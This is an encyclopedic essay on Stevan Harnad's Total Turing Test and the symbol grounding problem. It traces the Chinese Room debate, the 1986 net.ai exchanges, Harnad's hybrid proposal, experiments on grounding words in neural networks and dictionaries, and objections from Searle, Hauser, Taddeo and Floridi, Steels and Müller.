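# Harnad's Total Turing Test and the symbol grounding problem

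## From conversation to robots: how Harnad extended the Turing test, 1980–1991

The Total Turing Test is a criterion for judging whether a machine has a mind. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed it in the 1980s as a stronger version of the written conversation test that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A machine passes Harnad's version only if it can do everything people can do, both physically and in words, so well that people cannot tell it from a person. Harnad tied the test to what he named the symbol grounding problem, which is the problem of how the symbols inside a system can mean something to the system itself and not only to the people who read them.

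The Total Turing Test and the symbol grounding problem both grew out of a dispute over the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. People on all sides tended to confuse three separate questions: what a system can do, whether its words refer to things in the world, and whether it has experiences. A test of performance answers only the first, and Harnad and his critics disagreed mainly about how far it bears on the other two.

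### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. The new question is whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

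Turing chose typed messages to separate people's physical capacities from their intellectual ones, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The players may brag about their strength or charm, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", a rule Harnad later dropped.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, interpreted the test far more strictly. In his pen-pal test, the machine must correspond with a person on any subject, for as long as anyone wants to continue, without the person ever suspecting that it might be a machine. A program could get through five minutes using tricks that would fail over a month of letters, so passing the short test is little evidence that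 it could pass the long one.

Turing also answered the demand for proof that a machine has feelings. Professor Jefferson had argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that, by that standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. Rather than argue about this, he said, people keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Nobody can directly observe whether anyone else has experiences, a difficulty philosophers call the other-minds problem. Harnad adopted Turing's reply and relied on it much more heavily than Turing had.

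### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. His example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a person will answer no, even though the story leaves this out, and a program of Schank's kind could do the same.

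Searle then imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching strings of characters by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the strings he hands back answers, but Searle doesn't know this. In time he follows the rules so well that his answers match those of a native speaker, yet he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

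The most common objection is the systems reply, which holds that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would understand no more Chinese than before. Some defenders respond that a second subsystem in his head would understand Chinese without his knowing it. Searle replied that the only reason to believe in this subsystem is that it passes the test, and whether passing the test is enough is the point in dispute. He is right about that, but his confidence that he would find no understanding in himself is still a prediction about something nobody has ever done. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, accepts the prediction but grants that the argument is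 not a proof.

Harnad's paper also gives the clearest account of why Searle's argument works. The argument needs a premise that comes from Searle's opponents, that computation is implementation-independent. Under this premise, any physical system that runs the same program carries out the computation equally well, whatever it is made of.

1. Suppose that mental states are computational states, so that to understand Chinese is to run the right program.
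2. By implementation-independence, if one system understands Chinese because it runs that program, every system running it does.
3. Searle runs it and does not understand Chinese.
4. So no computer understands Chinese because it runs that program.

Step 2, implementation-independence, gets Searle past the other-minds problem. Ordinarily he could find out whether a computer understands only by being the computer, which is impossible. But if only the program matters, he can put himself in the relevant state by running the program, and then report whether he understands. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". Without implementation-independence, Searle's failure to understand is only a fact about Searle. His opponents can say that he lacks the right hardware, but then they have given up the claim that the program is what matters. Searle himself wrote that the separation of program from hardware,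 which had made strong AI attractive, "proves fatal".

Harnad draws a narrower conclusion from the argument than Searle did. He says only that if the computer does understand Chinese, the program is not the reason. The argument also applies only to what Harnad calls a symbol system, one that manipulates arbitrary tokens by rules that depend on the tokens' shape and not their meaning. If part of what a machine does is something other than manipulating symbols, Searle cannot do everything the machine does just by learning its program.

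### The debate on net.ai

As editor, Harnad had accepted Searle's paper and published it with twenty-seven commentaries. He thought the argument trivial, but his position barred him from replying to it in his own journal. He had a reply ready by the middle of the decade. It was published as *Minds, Machines and Searle* (Harnad, 1989), and a fuller statement of the Total Turing Test followed in 1991, but he was defending the test in public well before either date. On 27 September 1986 he posted a ten-point summary of the paper, titled *Searle, Turing, Symbols, Categories* (Harnad, 1986), to net.ai, a discussion group on the early computer network Usenet. He said he had been giving the paper as a talk for the past year, since about 1985, and invited any objection he had not yet rebutted. USACS (1987) included the same summary when it announced one of these talks the following February.

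In several of the ten points, Harnad criticises Searle. He says Searle confuses simulating a mechanism with building one, though nobody expects a simulated aeroplane to fly, and confuses testing a theory by computer with the informal test of whether people can tell the finished machine from a person. Searle also overlooks that fewer theories fit as the data grow, and that we have to understand the brain through theoretical models too. Like his opponents, he assumes that language can be separated from seeing and acting, and his choice between strong and weak AI leaves out other positions. In the remaining points, Harnad argues that symbol manipulation alone could in principle pass a test by teletype but could not pass any robot test, because sensors and motors are not symbolic. He concludes that Searle's argument fails against the robot, and that there is no reason to assume that everything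 between its sensors and motors is symbolic.

The first person to answer, Richard Rush, had never heard of a robot version of the Turing test and asked for an explanation. Daniel Simon asked why anyone should trust a judge's impressions, since ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist, had persuaded some clever people that it was intelligent. Harnad replied on 10 October that the test has a formal part, which requires the machine to be able to generate the whole of human performance, and an informal part, which requires that people be unable to tell its performance from a person's. Simon pressed him to say what such a test would look like. On 16 October Harnad offered a first approximation, which was to build a robot that can recognise, manipulate, sort, identify and describe the objects around it and respond appropriately to descriptions, and then see whether people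 can tell it from a person. He thought it would be a good result if the robot lived among people for several years without arousing suspicion and its close friends were shocked to learn the truth.

Simon objected that no one could define an appropriate response without going back to the judges. This seems a fair complaint, and Harnad had already partly conceded it. Harnad had compared the robot to a machine that composes music. Its designers first make it obey the rules of composition, then find out whether people like the results, because the rules came from people's taste. He doubted that anyone could write down in advance everything that guides such judgments. The Total Turing Test therefore sets a standard that a line of research might approach over decades, with no fixed criteria for marking a machine and no agreed moment at which it has passed.

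### What the test requires and what it leaves out

In Harnad's 1991 wording, the candidate must do, "in the real world of objects and people ...", and in a way that is "indistinguishable (to a person)" from how real people do it. The test still includes conversation, but now as one human ability among others.

A robot's appearance does not count in Harnad's test. Turing had hidden the machine so that its looks would not prejudice the judge, but Harnad thought this precaution was outdated because film audiences had already warmed to the metal robots of *Star Wars*. On net.ai, Jay Freeman imagined a robot that passes for human by covering itself in small video screens or tampering with the camera. Harnad replied that the robot should be a "DO-alike" and not a "LOOK-alike".

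The test requires the broad abilities of an ordinary person. In a post of 22 November 1986, carried by the AIList Digest (1986), Harnad asked only that a machine match someone undistinguished, whom an acquaintance might know for a lifetime without noticing anything odd. Skeptics about machines often ask for an Einstein, a standard that almost everyone alive would fail. Harnad remarked that many intelligent people cannot play high-level chess, but that no machine of the day could do everything the least intelligent of them could do.

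John Cugini objected on the newsgroup that people credit each other with minds partly because they have the same stuff inside their heads. Harnad replied that people were sure of one another's minds long before anyone knew what brains were for, and that the only way to tell what is relevantly brain-like in a strange device is to look at what the device can do. Yet he also allowed that reaction times, the effects of drugs and damage, and even the widening of the pupils are a kind of performance and so legitimate data. By 1991 he had moved these into a further test, the TTTT, in which the candidate matches a person down to the neurons and molecules. He guessed that nobody would need it, because whoever could build a machine that passes the Total Turing Test would already have solved the problems that matter.

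### Why conversation is not enough

Besides writing, people recognise, pick up, sort and use objects, and a theory that leaves these abilities out explains only part of the mind. Harnad also made the stronger claim that a machine without them would probably fail the pen-pal test, even though that test doesn't examine them directly. A correspondent who had never met an object would know about objects only from descriptions, like someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written in that same language. He cited evolution as evidence, since many species find their way about the world without language, but he knew of none that had language without the other abilities. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns the order in which animals acquired their abilities, and engineers need not follow that order.

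Harnad's argument from convergence starts from a general problem with theories, which philosophers call underdetermination. Different theories can fit the same data, and the fewer the data, the more theories fit. The AI programs of the time dealt with "toy" problems such as chess or a table-top of coloured blocks. Many different mechanisms can play chess, and most have nothing to do with how people think. Harnad compared these programs to laws of motion that hold only for some movements of some objects. One could invent endless laws of this kind, and hardly any would lead to the true ones. As a model has to account for more of what people do, fewer rival models fit, until only the ordinary uncertainty of science remains.

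This is a good reason to prefer a broad test to a narrow one, but a weak reason to stop exactly where Harnad does. On this view more data are always better, so the argument favours adding conversation to chess, bodily skill to conversation, and neurons to bodily skill. Harnad accepts this in principle. He draws the line at the Total Turing Test because he guesses that the neurons would add little, and a neuroscientist could guess otherwise without making a logical error.

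Anyone who tests conversation alone assumes that the mind is modular, with self-contained parts that a scientist can model one at a time, and that language is one of those parts. Harnad doubted this. He thought it unlikely that even the ability to play chess is independent of seeing, moving and reasoning, and held that if the mind does have modules, people will discover them by trying to build the whole. On the newsgroup, Michael Maxwell of Boeing offered evidence for modularity. His group had a program that parsed a large part of English grammar with no grasp of meaning, and patients with brain damage often lose one part of their language and keep another. Harnad replied that isolated fragments of mimicry convince nobody that a mind is present. That may be true, but it doesn't address Maxwell's point, which was about whether syntax is separable.

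Frank Adams, arguing from engineering, wrote that connecting symbols to the outside world is essentially a solved problem, and gave digital audio recording as an example. He concluded that someone with a program that passed the pen-pal test could extend it to pass the robot version with comparatively little extra work. Harnad had heard this argument so often at his talks that he called it "the triviality of transduction". He replied that recording a sound is very different from hearing it as an animal does, and that dividing a system into a clever symbolic core and simple attachments works for toy problems but may fail for a whole mind, which no one had yet built.

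### The transducer argument

Searle had already answered one robot objection in 1980. Critics at Yale had proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera for eyes and working arms and legs. Searle imagined himself inside the robot in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he does not know this and understands no more than he did in the room. Harnad thought the earlier robot replies were weak because the body was an arbitrary addition, and his own version starts from what the camera does.

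A camera contains a transducer, a device that turns one form of energy into another, here light into electrical signals. A programmer can simulate a transducer by computing the signals it would produce from a description of the light. But the simulation does not respond to light, just as a simulated furnace does not warm the room. A robot that navigates by sight must therefore do something other than computation, and implementation-independence does not apply to that part of what it does.

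Harnad then applies Searle's thought experiment to a hypothetical robot that has passed the Total Turing Test, and asks whether it really sees or only acts exactly as if it did. To show that it only acts that way, Searle must carry out everything that goes on inside the machine, as he did with Chinese, and report that seeing is missing. He could do this in two ways.

- He can take over after the sensors and work with the symbols they send him. He will not see anything. But he is not doing everything the robot does, since the sensors are doing some of it, and so his not seeing proves nothing about the whole. Here, Harnad says, the systems reply is perfectly correct.
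- He can do the sensors' work as well, by looking at the objects in front of the robot himself. Then he is doing everything. He is also seeing.

In the 1986 summary, Harnad wrote that Searle must either USE the transducers or BE them (Harnad's capitals). Either way, Searle fails to reproduce all of the robot's workings while leaving out the seeing. In the original story, he could answer the systems reply by memorising the rules and symbols, but no one can memorise the conversion of light into signals. In his own answer to the Yale critics, Searle takes the first option, working only with symbols that arrive from a camera he knows nothing about.

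The argument protects Harnad from a refutation, but it doesn't show that the robot sees. The robot may see or may only behave as if it does, and Searle's argument no longer rules out the first possibility. A reader may also suspect that the sensors are a small, unintelligent part of the robot and that Searle, sitting behind them, is still doing all the thinking. Critics pressed this objection through the 1990s. Harnad replied in 1986 that if the edges of the system cannot be symbolic, nobody is entitled to assume that the middle is. That is true, but the opposite can't be assumed either. To make it plausible that nonsymbolic processes extend deep into the system, he needed to explain how symbols get their connection to things.

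### What passing would not prove

Harnad defended the test by appealing to consistency. He argued that people credit each other with minds only because others behave as they do, so they have no ground for refusing to do the same for a robot that behaves that way too. Searle's reply to this kind of argument was that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. That reply works against someone who claims that understanding is simply performance. But Harnad claimed only that performance is the best evidence available, and he did not offer the test as proof that a machine has experiences.

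Harnad is blunt about how poor the evidence for a mind is. Removing experience from a complete theory of a robot that passes the Total Turing Test would change none of the theory's predictions about what the robot will do, so no further data would help. Experience differs in this way from quarks or superstrings, which nobody observes directly but which physicists' theories need to make correct predictions. Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, says that even a double that matched him neuron for neuron might have no mind. Natural selection could not favor an organism with a mind over an identical one without a mind either, since it can act only on what an organism does and how it is built.

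Physicists face a similar doubt, since their best model might match the world's behavior exactly even though the world follows different laws. This doesn't trouble them, because nobody has access to the world apart from the data. But people know from their own experience what it is like to have a mind, so they know what would be missing from a machine that only behaved as if it had one.

The same limit applies to what the test can show about meaning. In a footnote to the 1991 paper, Harnad argues that a thought can be about something only if there is something it is like to have the thought. Without that, he holds, there is no difference between really referring to a thing and acting as if one did. Many philosophers would tie reference less closely to experience. If Harnad is right, a robot could pick out, name and describe every object its words stand for as well as any person can, and we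 still would not know whether it meant anything by those words. He told the newsgroup in October 1986 that if the robot's builders did succeed in giving it experiences, only the robot would know for sure.

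## The symbol grounding problem and Harnad's proposed solution, 1990–2016

Harnad's argument about sensors defended his robot against Searle's objection, but it did not explain how a robot's symbols could become connected to the things they stand for. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) proposed an answer. Harnad first defined the kind of system that has the problem, because people used "symbolic" loosely and he wanted the strict sense from the theory of computation.

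### What a symbol system is

In this strict sense, a symbol system has eight features:

1. It contains tokens, which are physical marks or events with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules determine what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules themselves consist of tokens.
4. The rules depend only on a token's shape, never on its meaning.
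5. They work by combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are atomic, with no smaller tokens inside them.
7. Others are strings built from atomic tokens.
8. People can interpret the whole system and all its parts consistently, for example as describing objects or states of affairs.

Doing long addition from written instructions fits the definition. The digits are arbitrary marks, the numerals are strings of digits, and a pupil could carry the one correctly without knowing what a number is. A thermostat doesn't fit because, although it can be described as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", nothing inside it spells out that rule, and it has no parts that could be recombined to make other rules.

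Harnad also excluded neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units, from his definition of symbol systems. He agreed with Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two leading defenders of the symbolic theory of mind, that a network's connections do not break down into pieces that recombine according to a grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this a severe weakness, but Harnad thought it also meant that networks did not have the grounding problem, which by his definition only symbol systems have.

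### The Chinese/Chinese dictionary

The problem lies in the eighth feature. A symbol system always has an interpretation, but its users supply that interpretation. Searle's Chinese Room illustrated this, and Harnad added another example with an easier and a harder version.

In the easier version, someone who already speaks another language has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word leads only to more Chinese characters, never to anything the learner understands. This is difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists manage something similar with ancient scripts, using word frequencies and guesses about what their writers would have discussed. But they also have a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world.

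In the harder version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thought such a learner could not learn Chinese, even with a whole library of Chinese literature. For him this is the symbol grounding problem, because a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position as the learner. The example is persuasive because it is hard to imagine where the first meaning would come from, but Harnad doesn't prove that it could not come from the patterns among the symbols.

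Harnad thought the symbol grounding problem already showed in the behaviour of AI programs. A program might answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then fail to infer that a telephone stays where it is when someone hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers could add the missing fact, but another gap would soon appear. Harnad blamed these failures on ungrounded symbols. This is plausible, but a program with too few facts could make the same mistakes.

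In a footnote, Harnad limited the problem to models of cognition. If symbol manipulation gives engineers a good automated dictionary, they have no reason to demand that its symbols mean anything to the machine. He added that grounding might still improve the performance of some AI systems, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### From seeing a horse to describing a zebra

Harnad then asked what a system would need in order to do what he had required of his robot on net.ai, from recognising and handling objects to responding to descriptions of them. He set handling aside, assuming that an account of perception would extend to movement. This is a large assumption, because his test requires a body. To explain the other abilities, he proposed three kinds of internal representation.

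An iconic representation of a horse is an internal copy of the shape the horse casts on the viewer's retina. To judge how alike two horses look, the system lays one copy over the other and registers how much they differ. It can do this without being able to recognise a horse, and it can tell a striped surface from a plain one in the same way.

To identify a horse, the system has to decide whether something belongs to a category. Copies are not enough for this, because the endlessly many shapes that horses cast blend into those of mules and donkeys. The system needs a detector that discards most of the copy and keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad called the result a categorical representation. Evolution may have provided a few of these detectors, but people must learn most of them. The system can then attach the name "horse"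 to one detector and "stripes" to another.

These names are still only labels. A system that produces "horse" whenever a horse appears has not yet stated that this is a horse, because it cannot combine the name with others to say something true or false. Symbolic representations add this ability. Harnad's example was:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

The names "horse" and "stripes" have sensorimotor grounding because the system can pick out horses and stripes with its senses. "Zebra" is grounded indirectly, since it gets its meaning from those names through the description "horse with stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could use the description to recognise one at first sight.

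Harnad illustrated his dictionary example with the actual Chinese entry for "zebra", which means "striped horse". A learner with no first language would see only another string of shapes. But someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and knows the characters for them, can use the entry to find a zebra.

The formula is crude, since a horse in a striped blanket would satisfy it, and a real language also needs words such as "not" and "all". Harnad claimed only that some set of words must be directly grounded, and that descriptions could then supply the rest. He did not insist that "horse" be in that set.

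Harnad suggested that a neural network could find the features that distinguish a horse, a step his scheme had left open. The network would receive the iconic copies along with feedback about the right names, and would adjust its connections until it named the copies correctly. His hybrid was meant to use the network to connect names to objects and a symbol system to combine those names into statements, since neither could do both alone.

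Many philosophers and psychologists doubted that the distinguishing features exist. Ludwig Wittgenstein had discussed how hard it is to find anything common to all games, and critics held that there is likewise nothing common to every sight of a horse. Harnad replied that nobody had yet looked properly, and that people could not sort things by sight as well as they do if nothing they saw distinguished the categories. This is convincing if a "feature" can be any pattern a network could learn, however complicated, but it doesn't show that horses share a feature anyone could name.

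### When the symbols count as grounded

Harnad gave two tests for whether a system's symbols have the meanings people read into them. The formal test is whether the system has the eight features. The behavioural test is whether it can tell apart, name and describe everything its symbols refer to. He argued that if a system passes both, the meanings belong to the system itself, because its own abilities determine what its symbols stand for.

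Harnad's hybrid proposal fits awkwardly with the formal test. The fourth feature requires rules that depend purely on the arbitrary shapes of tokens, but in the hybrid the sensory copies and detectors also affect what happens to the symbols. Harnad presented this extra constraint as an advantage and said he knew of no formal analysis of such systems.

In another footnote, Harnad connected the behavioural test to the Total Turing Test, writing that a model with all these abilities, both linguistic and bodily, would pass the Total Turing Test and "would be grounded in the world". The pen-pal test could not establish this, because it checks only how a system exchanges symbols for other symbols. In the 1990 paper, passing the Total Turing Test therefore shows that a system's words refer to things. Harnad added that passing does not guarantee "subjective meaning", though a system with abilities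 on a human scale would come as close as anyone could hope to get. In a footnote published a year later, he took the stricter view that nothing could really be about anything without experience.

### Teaching a network a word by description

In *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2000) tested whether grounding can pass from old words to new ones. They trained ten small neural networks on pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles in different sizes and positions. Each network had an artificial retina of 49 units and six more units for names.

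The networks first learned to sort the shapes, responding to each with the largest example of its kind, and then to name them. Next, with the retina switched off, they learned to pair the names "circle" and "square" with a new word, "symmetric", and the names "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric". (Ellipses and rectangles are also symmetric in the ordinary sense, but the networks only had to learn the label.) Finally, the researchers showed the networks the shapes alone to see whether they would produce the new words, which had never been paired with a picture.

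Eight of the ten networks succeeded, against three of ten control networks that had skipped the naming stage. The trained networks gave the right new word 92 per cent of the time and the controls 63 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Learning to sort the shapes had made the task easier by bringing circles closer to squares, and ellipses closer to rectangles, in the networks' internal representations. Cangelosi and colleagues acknowledged this and called the model a toy.

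They also tried Harnad's own example. After learning to name horses, turtles, stripes and spots, the networks learned from names alone that "horse" with "stripes" is "zebra" and that "turtle" with "spots" is "sportoise". Eight of ten then named the new animals correctly, and none of the controls did. The reported rates of correct naming were 83 per cent for the networks and 7 per cent for the controls, but the results printed for each control don't fit the 7 per cent figure. Six of the ten controls named at least half of the zebras correctly and got every sportoise wrong, as they would if they called both animals zebras. The controls still failed to learn the distinction, so the main result stands, but the margin is smaller than the percentages suggest.

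The title contrasts "toil", learning a category by trial and error, with "theft", learning it from other people's words. The experiment tested only theft. *Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis* (Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, 2002) describes a separate simulation that compared the two. Simulated foragers learned by trial and error to eat mushrooms with one feature and to mark the location of those with a second feature. They then had to learn to return to mushrooms that had both. Toilers learned this from the mushrooms' features, with correction. Thieves could not see the features and learned from other foragers' calls.

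Thieves returned correctly to 55 mushrooms and Toilers to 44. When the two groups competed, with the 20 most successful foragers producing the next generation, Thieves took over the whole population in fewer than ten generations. The conditions favoured Thieves, because mushrooms were so plentiful that foragers lost nothing by sharing what they knew. The result shows that indirect grounding can be useful to a learner when others share information honestly.

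### How many words need direct grounding?

Descriptions may supply most meanings, but a learner must get some words another way. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014; journal version 2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, calculated how many for four English dictionaries. They treated each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every word used in a definition to the word it defines, and ignored grammatical words such as "if" and "is".

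A dictionary of six words shows how the calculation works.

| Word | Definition | Words the learner must know first |
|---|---|---|
| light | not dark | dark |
| dark | not light | light |
| parent | one who has a child | child |
| child | one who has a parent | parent |
| night | when it is dark | dark |
| bedtime | night for a child | night, child |

"Light" and "dark" are defined in terms of each other, and so are "parent" and "child". A learner who knows no word in such a circle cannot learn any of its words from their definitions, because each definition uses another unknown word. A learner who knows at least one word in every circle can learn all the rest. Tracing the unknown words back through their definitions must then end at a word whose definition uses only known words. The learner can learn that word and repeat the process. For example, someone who knows "dark" and "child" can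 work out "light", "night" and "parent", and then "bedtime". Someone who knows only "dark" and "night" cannot work out "parent" or "child".

The smallest grounding sets here have two words, one from each circle, and there are four such sets. To narrow the search in a real dictionary, the researchers removed words that appear in no definition, then repeated this with the remaining words until there were none left to remove. In the example, this removes "bedtime" and then "night". They called what remains the Kernel.

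| Dictionary | Words (first meanings only) | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, about 1.5 per cent of the words, or slightly fewer, would be enough to define all the others. For the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries, the smallest sets are less than a quarter the size of the 2,000-word controlled vocabulary that the editors had set out to use for every definition. No known method finds the smallest set quickly for every large network. For WordNet and Merriam-Webster, several days of computing gave only nearly optimal answers, so the true minimum for each may be a little lower.

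Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also found that, on average, people learn Kernel words earlier than other words and use them more often, as one would expect if children ground some words directly and use them to learn others. But the effects were modest, and the age difference shrank considerably once the researchers allowed for how common the words are.

The calculation treats a definition as an unordered list of words and each word as having one meaning. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) identifies the reliance on first definitions as a limitation of this work. A learner who knew only the 373 words would also need grammar to understand a definition. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues thought that almost certainly no one first learns a minimal set through the senses and then everything else from definitions. They expected people to mix the two throughout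 life, and insisted only that the first words must come from direct experience. The mathematics shows that some meanings must come from outside the definitions, and how few could be enough, but it does not show that they must come through the senses.

### Has anyone solved the problem?

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and rejected them all. They required a solution to meet what they called the zero semantical commitment condition. The machine may start with sensors, memory and learning procedures, but no meanings may be built into it or supplied from outside by anyone who already has them.

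Harnad's hybrid fails this condition because someone has to choose the training pictures for its networks and label the ones that show horses. A network that finds patterns without labels still has built-in biases, and a person has to check whether its groupings make sense. Taddeo and Floridi made the same objection to the shape-naming networks, whose trainers already knew what a circle was.

Taddeo and Floridi took the condition from Harnad's own demand that meaning be intrinsic to the system rather than supplied by an interpreter. But a system that depends on a teacher while it learns need not depend on an interpreter afterwards. Once a network has learned to pick out horses, it can go on doing so without the trainer. From the start, Harnad had also allowed for innate detectors and corrective feedback. Taddeo and Floridi are really asking how meaning could arise where there was none before,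 which is a good question but a harder one than how a particular system's words connect to things.

The AI researcher Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, reached the opposite conclusion, though he shared some of their objections. He argued that a real solution needs robots that develop their own categories and words. He therefore did not count Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that followed commands such as going to the next room and approaching a pyramid, because its programmers had worked out what every word meant. He also excluded machines that learn from labelled examples, since people choose the examples and the concepts.

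His team programmed existing robots, including Sony's dog-like and humanoid models, to do this. In one experiment, two robots look at a set of colour samples. The speaker picks one and looks for a colour category that distinguishes it from the others, creating one if none works. It then says its word for the category, or invents one, such as "wabado". The hearer guesses which sample the speaker meant and points to it. After a success, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used. When 20 agents played many such games, their words and colour categories gradually converged until the agents almost always succeeded. Steels took this success as the objective test of whether the agents had grounded their symbols.

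Unlike the networks of 2000, the robots invented their own words, but Steels's team designed the game and decided what counted as winning. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, asked for whom the robots' success was a success. He also thought that no solution could satisfy the zero commitment condition, not even the one Taddeo and Floridi later proposed themselves. He argued that using a word correctly or incorrectly requires a standard of success, and therefore a goal. If the machine has a goal, its builders have broken the condition. If it has none, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, which Taddeo and Floridi agreed has no meanings.

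Müller suggested separating the easy problem of reproducing the behaviour and function of meaning in a machine from the hard problem, which involves the experience of understanding. Steels had made progress only on the easy problem. Even there, the colour game falls well short of what Harnad asked for in 1990. Its players only attach single words to categories, a step Harnad's system completes before it can describe a zebra. Steels reported other experiments in which robots developed words for spatial relations and some grammar, but none of his robots could do more than a small part of what the Total Turing Test requires.

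## Objections to the test and Harnad's replies, 1990–2001

Searle thought that if a robot passed the Total Turing Test, it would prove nothing about the robot's mind. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, a commentary on one of Harnad's articles, Searle (1993) wrote that behaviour is one way of finding out about a mind but is no part of what a mind is. An electric engine and a petrol engine can produce the same power even though they work differently inside. He thought Harnad had added sensors to the computer only to escape the Chinese Room, without studying how brains produce thought.

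### Searle inside the robot

In another version of the same commentary, Searle treated Harnad's robot as a variant of the robot reply he had answered in 1980. He again imagined himself in place of the robot's computer, and this time he manipulates Chinese symbols in a way that makes the robot say, "I just saw a big fat Buddha". Searle sees nothing in this scenario, and he said that the robot doesn't either.

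Harnad's transducer argument already covered this case, because Searle leaves the sensors' work to the robot. Searle therefore imagined that he is blind from damage to his visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, while the light-sensitive cells in his eyes still work perfectly. If the robot uses those cells as its sensors, the sensors are part of Searle, but he still sees nothing. Searle thought that if Harnad insisted that even this was not the whole system, the claim would become trivial, since anything identical to Searle would have a mind.

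The new example is better than the old one, but it leaves out a step. Cells in the eye do not produce Chinese symbols, so something else must turn their signals into symbols that Searle can read, and Searle does not do that conversion. He also assumes that everything behind the sensors is symbol manipulation, which Harnad had refused to grant since 1986.

In *Harnad responds*, Harnad agreed that no test guarantees a mind, not even one that compares neurons, and asked what Searle would do instead. He did not address the damaged cortex. Searle held that an artificial brain must duplicate the relevant causal powers of a real one, just as an aeroplane must overcome gravity but doesn't need feathers. Harnad asked how anyone could tell which powers are relevant. He proposed building something that can do everything the brain can do and finding out what it needs.

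Harnad was less sure about grounding. Searle had written that the word "grounding" is unnecessary if it means having content and irrelevant if it means anything else. Harnad replied that only a conscious mind has meanings of its own. A grounded robot still differs from a book, he argued, because it interacts with the objects its symbols are about in ways that fit the interpretation of those symbols. But he left open whether this gives the symbols a meaning of their own or only a stronger form of the meaning that readers lend to a book, and he thought that neither evidence nor logic could settle the question. This is a considerable retreat from his 1990 argument that the meanings of a system with the right abilities are intrinsic to it, and it makes passing the test nearly as uncertain a sign of meaning as it is of experience.

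### Hauser's dilemma

In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) raised the opposite objection, that Turing's original test was good enough and Harnad had made it harder without good reason. His main argument is a dilemma about Harnad's conjecture that people's command of language depends on their ability to perceive and handle things.

- If the conjecture is true, a machine that passes the pen-pal test must already have the bodily abilities. The pen-pal test therefore detects them too, and the Total Turing Test is unnecessary.
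- If the conjecture is false, a machine could have a full command of language without a body. It would fail the Total Turing Test, so failing that test would not show that a machine lacks language.

Eight years later, at a referee's suggestion, Harnad answered Hauser in a footnote to *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001). If the conjecture is true, engineers who want a machine that can correspond like a person will have to give it the bodily abilities that only the Total Turing Test checks directly. Judges would also find it easier to catch out a robot than a pen-pal, because they would have more evidence. These are good reasons for a researcher to aim at the robot, but they don't show that passing the pen-pal test would be insufficient. Harnad accepts that, if the conjecture is true, a machine that passed the pen-pal test would give us as good a basis for inferring a mind as we could expect.

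Harnad did not expect an ungrounded symbol system to pass the pen-pal test, but he wrote that if one did, "then it would not have a mind". A program that corresponded with people for a lifetime using only symbol manipulation would refute his conjecture about language, but he would still not conclude that it understood a word.

So a machine could prove Harnad wrong about what language requires, but no amount of conversation could prove to him that a symbol system has a mind. His confidence that it has none comes entirely from the Chinese Room, as Hauser had said it would. Hauser, who did not share that confidence, doubted that anyone can say what it would be like to memorise such a program and use it to converse fluently. Someone who managed this might well feel that they understood the language, even without knowing that it was Chinese. He added that the mere possibility of passing the test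 without understanding refutes a definition of thought based on the test, but does not discredit its practical use.

Even if one accepts the Chinese Room argument, the conditional is slightly too strong. Harnad concedes in another footnote that Searle's argument rules out a mind in the symbol system "but not the computer", which might still have one because of its hardware. The conditional also leaves out bodiless machines that do something besides manipulating symbols. Harnad made his exception only for purely computational candidates and allowed that other kinds of machine might take the pen-pal test.

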